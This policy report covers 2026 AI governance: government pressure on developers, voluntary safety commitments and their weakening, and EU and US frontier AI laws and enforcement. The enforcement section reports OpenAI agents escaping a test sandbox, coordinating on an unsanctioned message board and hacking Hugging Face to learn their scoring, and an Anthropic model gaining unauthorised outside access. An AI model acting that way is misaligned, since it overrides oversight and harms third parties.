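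A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, because the commitments are voluntary. If it has no auditor on 1 January, it faces embarrassment and any response the administration chooses, which after June could include export controls. Its legal risk would be clearer if it falsely told customers it had hired one, because the Federal Trade Commission could then act against it.

Anthropic has more reason to worry than the other companies. Lutnick explicitly linked its June commitments to the possible return of the licence requirement, which makes his letter a regulatory threat in the narrow sense. The Accord's deadlines are closer to an expectation. They also address one criticism of the June restrictions, because all six companies have the same dates.

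### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, is the main constitutional limit on official pressure. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to discourage the sale of books that it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone. It sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers followed up with visits. A major wholesaler stopped selling the listed books, and the Supreme Court held that the state's informal pressure was unconstitutional censorship.

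In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated breaches if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not use threats of official action to punish or suppress its speech. To tell the difference, courts consider the official's authority, the wording and tone, how the recipient understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. The association's victory had limited practical value because an appeals court held in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages.

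In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, alleging that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts about Covid-19 and elections, so the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the particular restrictions they complained about or was likely to do so again.

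These cases leave a large gap because a company under pressure, which is in the best position to sue, usually wants to stay on good terms with its regulator. Its customers may be more willing to sue, but they have to prove that the government caused their loss. A software firm that had to wait 13 days for GPT-5.6, for example, would have to show that the White House was responsible for the delay, and the White House has said that the decision was OpenAI's.

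The cases also protect speech, but much of what officials want from AI developers has little to do with it. An official who threatens a company over a security flaw may coerce it without trying to suppress anyone's views. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says that Fable and its answers are arguably "informational materials", which some American sanctions law protects. Legion Legaltech made the same argument in its lawsuit. If courts accepted it, free-speech law could limit many more demands on developers.

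### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A dispute over government contracts has been the clearest test of how free-speech law applies to AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its own security. The designation put Anthropic on a Pentagon blacklist.

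A government, like any customer, can refuse to buy a product if it dislikes the terms, but it may not use a security power to punish a company for its speech. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* concern officials who pressured one business to silence someone else, whereas Anthropic complained that the government had punished the speaker directly. The main question was therefore why officials had imposed the sanction, rather than whether they had made a threat.

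In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This concern is understandable, because a military that relies on a model would not want its supplier to be able to change or restrict it during an operation. However, most companies that provide AI over the internet can alter their models, so this reasoning could apply to many suppliers that have never argued with the Pentagon.

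Because the designations rest on different laws, Anthropic could win in California and remain on the blacklist. On 13 October, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

Some people saw the export controls as part of the same dispute. Rozenshtein quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the controls by writing that the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever". But a White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated. Anthropic could cite such a remark from Hegseth as evidence of hostility, but he did not sign the export order, and Amazon's report gave Commerce a separate reason to act.

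The Pentagon sanctioned Anthropic for insisting on limits to how customers could use its model. Four months later, Commerce sanctioned the company because officials thought its safeguards were too weak. In September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers, which temporarily reduced outside scrutiny. Official pressure made Fable harder to misuse, but other officials are likely to use the same power to get safeguards removed.

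A safety statute would only partly help with this. Congress could state the risks that justify restricting a model, and a company could then challenge an order that served some other purpose. But the government would still have its export and procurement powers unless Congress narrowed those too.

### Pressure that outsiders cannot see

Álvarez Ugarte sorts official pressure along two axes, according to whether it is public or private and whether it is formal or informal. The events of 2026 supply an example of each combination:

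| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | Officials' calls to Anthropic before the export order | Lutnick's letter of 12 June, until Bloomberg published it |
| **Public** | Sacks's posts on social media about Anthropic's refusal | Trump's executive order of 2 June |

Some of these forms of pressure are much stronger than others. Lutnick's letter imposed a requirement and threatened penalties, while the executive order only invited developers to take part in a framework. The grid sorts them by how visible they are to outsiders. Anyone can read the executive order, but there is no public record of the phone calls, so people still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix Fable.

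Álvarez Ugarte doubts that courts can control this kind of pressure. Threats look much like ordinary policy discussions, and a judge can often recognise one only by reading the whole series of messages, which seldom become public unless someone sues. Álvarez Ugarte proposes making routine communications between officials and companies more transparent, and thinks this would reduce the risk of abuse while still letting officials press companies effectively.

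The export order gives some support to this idea. While the letter was secret, lawyers had to guess at its legal basis, and Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible". Once Bloomberg published the letter, critics could show that it cited a regulation on military intelligence and did not mention the jailbreak.

The usual objection to disclosure is that it would make companies and officials less candid. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model should tell the government the same day, but it may wait or say less if hackers, rivals and shareholders could read its email a week later. Officials might also stop putting requests in writing, and the public would know even less than before.

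A disclosure rule could avoid some of these problems by covering only basic facts, such as the date, who took part, what officials asked for and whether they mentioned a consequence. The government could publish these after a delay and keep technical details secret, since companies need confidentiality mostly for the details of a flaw and the public mostly needs to know what officials demanded. The rule would not stop an official from making a threat informally, and a log that recorded only "discussed model security" would be useless. But in June, such a rule could have settled whether officials asked Anthropic to fix the model and how long they gave the company.

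Courts outside the United States offer companies much less guidance. Álvarez Ugarte finds that neither European nor Latin American courts have treated the legality of regulatory threats as a problem, and that only a handful of scholars have examined the subject from a European perspective. European courts may have had few chances to rule on such threats, because companies rarely sue the officials who regulate them, so the lack of rulings doesn't imply approval. A European publisher in the position of Bantam Books could argue that the threats violated its freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, but it would have few precedents to cite.

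## Do AI developers keep commitments that no law enforces?

Leading AI developers have kept many of their voluntary commitments, particularly those that take little effort and are easy to check. Most companies that promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and manage severe risks from their models, have done so. But these frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. By mid-2026, four of the largest developers had also weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, which was to stop work on a model they couldn't make safe.

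### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous weaknesses (known as red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, research the risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

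Sixteen companies, nine of which had signed the White House commitments, made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

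The Seoul text also let companies change their approach as the science developed, provided that they announced the changes and gave their reasons.

### Who published a framework

In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four companies that had published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve. Ten of these were among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later. Six signatories had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, which signed at Seoul, appear on neither list.

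The Seoul deadline probably explains some of this increase. It can't explain all twelve frameworks, since Anthropic had published its first in September 2023, eight months before the summit. But this was also an easy promise to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document. Judging whether the document is any good, or whether the company follows it, takes much more work.

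### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

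The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. But they calculated that a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and a company that copied its peers could reach 75%. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI developers would not need to invent them.

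Ten of the twelve frameworks got at least half marks for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. The twelve did much worse on risks that nobody has identified yet, where nine scored zero, and on measures against losing control of an AI system, where the median score was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The main weakness of this audit is that it measures only whether a promise is written down. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was far too high. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scores were generous.

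The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at what companies do as well as what they write. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, although not every expert graded every area. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

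The leading companies did best on sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+ and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The experts complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds and that some leave too much power with executives. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can override the company's safety advisory group.

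These grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises, because they also reflect military contracts and lawsuits over users' deaths, which the commitments of 2023 and 2024 did not specifically cover. On a few indicators, companies score better for agreeing with the institute, such as by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so it is hard to tell why OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in six months.

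### Whether companies did what they said

Wang and colleagues made the most direct check. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the 16 companies' own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator for every company separately. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%, and the results varied a great deal by type of promise:

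| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is slightly inflated because companies that make no sound or images got full marks for labelling them. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, apparently because it records the software company Palantir as meeting none of that promise in one place and all of it in another.

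A company that scored zero in this audit may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on reporting what models can do required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reason not to disclose details of their security, so some that scored zero on protecting their model weights may have protected them well. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had announced agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. Another company could have briefed officials every month without announcing it and still scored zero.

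Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. A promise to "protect children" doesn't specify how much protection is enough, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

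One proposal is for companies to publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part of it. This would help with most commitments, but for model security, an outside auditor who could inspect the private evidence would be more useful.

The results by company show how much depends on what an audit measures:

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
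|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Apple | 13% | No framework scored | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

Google does well in the first column and poorly in the second because Wang and colleagues credited it for things it had already done, whereas Stelling and colleagues marked it down for vague promises about the future, such as that its safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company that does quite a lot for safety but promises little is free to do less the next year.

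The six highest scorers on the White House commitments all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's existing business practices. If so, some of the high scores reflect what these companies would have done anyway.

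### Late reports and weaker wording

Some companies kept their promises late. Three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to tests before release had not yet given AISI the agreed access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a model card, the standard document on a model's abilities, limits and test results, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but the public was already using the model, and that label did not make it any safer for them.

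xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further. It had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues found that it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. They also compared xAI's draft framework of February 2025 with the final version of that August. The draft set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version left them out. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

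Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the later one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outsider could have used the old example to argue that a model that doubled the pace of research had reached the threshold, but the company could now reply that a doubling is not substantial.

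Neither company clearly justified these changes, so both fell short of the Seoul commitments, which require signatories to give reasons when they change their approach. They may have had good reasons. A threshold that looked sensible in February can turn out to measure the wrong thing by August, and a company can improve its internal safety work while simplifying its public documents. But a company most needs to explain itself when it removes a threshold that its own model has already passed, as xAI did with its hacking threshold.

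### The promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that commitment.

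Competition was central to Anthropic's explanation for narrowing its safety pledge. The company said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. It had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it had not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported in *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

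A pause by the most careful developer could plausibly leave the most dangerous work to less careful ones, and the world might be no safer. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals. A promise to pause also requires nothing of a company until it builds a model dangerous enough to trigger the pause, and by then rivals are likely to be close behind. If competition justifies dropping the promise, it was never likely to hold when it was needed.

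Anthropic at least changed its promise openly. It published its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require, and the new policy provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that withdrawing a promise harms a company even when it has a strong reason. Part of that harm is that governments and other companies have less reason to believe its next promise.

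The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and that some companies had made their commitments depend on what competitors do. Some of these changes came before 2026. OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release since April 2025, and Anthropic's previous policy had said that it might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Over the same period, as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, the leading companies published more detailed frameworks but weakened the most demanding promise in them, the pledge to pause.

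Conditions of this kind can lower standards across an industry. Suppose three developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless a rival releases a similar model without it. If one of them drops the safeguard, the other two may follow without breaking their promises. The Frontier Model Forum, however, has said that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

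A promise to pause if everyone else does is less harmful, because it doesn't give anyone a reason to lower their standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause in mid-2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. But they wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and no company offered to go first. Such a promise has little effect now, but would be useful if governments negotiated a pause.

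### What the commitments achieved

Voluntary commitments can be worthwhile even if companies break some of them. They spread a practice that few companies had in 2024 and made it easier to compare companies. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic commits to an annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, which makes it harder for a rival to call such a review impractical.

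Commitments also gave lawmakers something to codify. GovAI credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators could require other developers to do what some already did, which is quicker than designing new rules. But when a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, as California now can, the company's lawyers have a reason to weaken its commitments, for example by replacing "will" with "may".

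Supporters also say that companies should be able to revise their promises as they learn more. This is reasonable, and some revisions have been improvements. Google DeepMind's updates removed useful detail, but they also extended its framework to cover manipulation and AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It is hard to tell an improvement from a retreat. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing copies of most versions of its policy with the changes marked, and any other company could do the same with almost no effort.

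### Would a law have done better?

A broken promise doesn't show that a law would have worked. A company might break a promise because it never meant to keep it, because the work was too expensive, or because nobody knew what the promise required. A law with penalties would help with a company that never meant to comply, but a law that said only "protect children" would be as hard to interpret as a promise in the same words. A law can also go unenforced, as Britain's early factory laws did. A kept promise doesn't show that a law is unnecessary, either. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models.

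To measure the effect of a commitment, researchers would need to compare companies that made it with similar companies that didn't, as King and Lenox did for thousands of chemical plants. There are too few frontier AI developers for this. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, while Mistral and Z.ai signed but published no framework. All four got a D- or an F in the Safety Index. Signing seems to have made little difference to Mistral and Z.ai, but this is weak evidence because the four companies are based in different countries and have different resources.

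The promise to pause is the commitment that a law could most clearly improve on. Anthropic said that it could not stop alone while its competitors continued, and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' involvement. A law that applied to all the leading developers would remove that objection. If it applied only to American companies, those companies could make the same argument about Chinese competitors.

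## What do binding AI laws require, and have they been enforced?

Most binding laws on frontier AI require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires them to reduce the risks their models create. Enforcement is very new. By early December 2026, the European Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies and California had sued OpenAI, but no regulator was known to have fined a developer under a law written for frontier models.

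### What each law asks for

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. American bills that required much more than this failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law.

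California's SB 53, the first of the American laws, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes a company's own promises legally binding. The company can change those promises at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not mislead the public about whether it is complying.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's SB 53, but gives developers less time to report an incident. Illinois's S.B. 315, approved in 2026, has the same reporting deadlines as SB 53 and also requires developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. Legislators in California and New York removed similar requirements from their bills, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. New York's legislators also removed whistleblower protections.

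The laws cover developers based on how much computing is used to train their models. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) is ten times the European one.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the full duties** | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500m a year | Same as California |
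| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| **Enforcer** | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
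| **In force** | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The penalties differ greatly. For a developer with a turnover of €20bn, the EU's maximum fine would be €600m. If finishing a promised test would delay a model and cost the developer $50m in sales, California's $1m fine would not deter it from skipping the test, although the bad publicity might.

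The laws also define incidents differently. American legislators focused mostly on catastrophes, and SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in damage. In California, a developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone is hurt, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The European code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. If a model breaks into another company's servers, its developer could therefore have to report the incident under the European code but not under California law.

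### How the EU combines a broad duty with a detailed code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The article does not specify which tests to run or how far to reduce a risk, so most of its duties are binding general principles.

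A developer first has to work out whether it is covered. The Act presumes that a model above the computing threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The developer then chooses how to show compliance. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the broad duties into steps. A company that signs it agrees to write a framework, set the level of risk it will accept, test each model against that level, and go ahead only if the result is acceptable. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model. It must normally use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. According to CSIS, industry said that the outside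 evaluation requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but no immunity. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow it, and can count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine.

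A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under the Act and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could, for example, go through the code measure by measure and explain what it does instead. If it uses its own staff where the code calls for outside evaluators, it has to persuade the Commission that this is adequate, and it may not learn whether it has succeeded until officials ask questions. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both have to explain how they comply in the areas covered by the parts they didn't sign.

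The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, describes the powers it gained on 2 August 2026, and a Chinese business journalist, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists them by article:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it.
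3. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that breaks its duties, refuses access or gives misleading answers.

These powers give European regulators the middle steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. An official who doubts a company's answer can inspect the model before deciding whether to ban it. American officials skipped these middle steps when they forced Anthropic's models offline in June.

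### The Commission's first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler had found the office "very cooperative" before August. Officials now expected companies to have checked whether the Act covered their models, prepared their documents, and either signed the code or complied "another way". Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

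TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent the first formal requests to more than 30 companies. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed away from voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training data.

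The Commission also began to threaten providers. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his reminder that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Unlike Narayan's threat in Britain, this one referred to powers that the Commission already had.

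In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Unlike AISI, which could only have asked again, the Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer.

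Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the model in the Hugging Face case was experimental. But Article 55 obliges developers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. If the exclusion applies, the Commission will have little say over a model until its developer decides to market it. Narayan's request not to release an uncontrolled system has the same gap.

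The Commission was not known to have fined anyone or restricted a model by early December. That is unsurprising after four months, since officials must first gather evidence and hear the company's side. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The first accusation under California's SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026, and its chief executive said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

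OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. It also called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the same documents, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

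The dispute exposes a weakness in any law that makes companies follow their own rules. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. Courts often read ambiguous contract terms against the party that drafted them, but SB 53 doesn't require judges to read a company's own rules that way.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Johnston may be right that the law requires little, but before it took effect in January, a watchdog could accuse OpenAI only of breaking a promise, not of breaking the law.

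### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment meant to isolate them, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later.

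California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two laws on its cover, neither of them SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The other is the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, an old legal category for things that endanger or obstruct the community, such as a polluted river.

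Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving and endangering people. The company had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint adds that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that in one case agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

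Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even an enforcer with the legal power to demand evidence can struggle to find out what happened inside a laboratory.

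OpenAI says that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said that the company takes the problem seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. He said that since July it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions.

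The fact that other companies have the same problem would not excuse a misleading statement, so it does little to answer the deception claim. It is more relevant to whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable, because a court may compare the company with its competitors. The nuisance claim is also less familiar legally. Bonta has to persuade a judge that experiments on a company's own computers threaten the general public, and the list of more than 80 incidents may matter more for this than the attack on Hugging Face alone.

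### Why use older laws?

Under SB 53, Bonta could have sought only a civil penalty. Under the older laws, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the practices he objects to. The break-in also injured nobody, so it may not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Bonta could still rely on SB 53 in a case under the Unfair Competition Law, because a breach of almost any other law can count as an unlawful practice under that law.

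The court order would probably matter more than the penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total could reach $200,000. It could be far higher if the judge instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled.

Bonta also had authority under a binding agreement that he signed with OpenAI in 2025 as a condition of letting the company restructure. The agreement included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, says that one of them was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. An official who controls something a company needs can get it to accept binding duties without a new law, but those duties apply only to that company.

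Other plaintiffs also rely on general law. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive over harms to ChatGPT users, alleging deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over similar harms, according to Boone. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same California statute as Bonta and draws heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs such as these groups can sue under this law only if they have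 lost money or property themselves.

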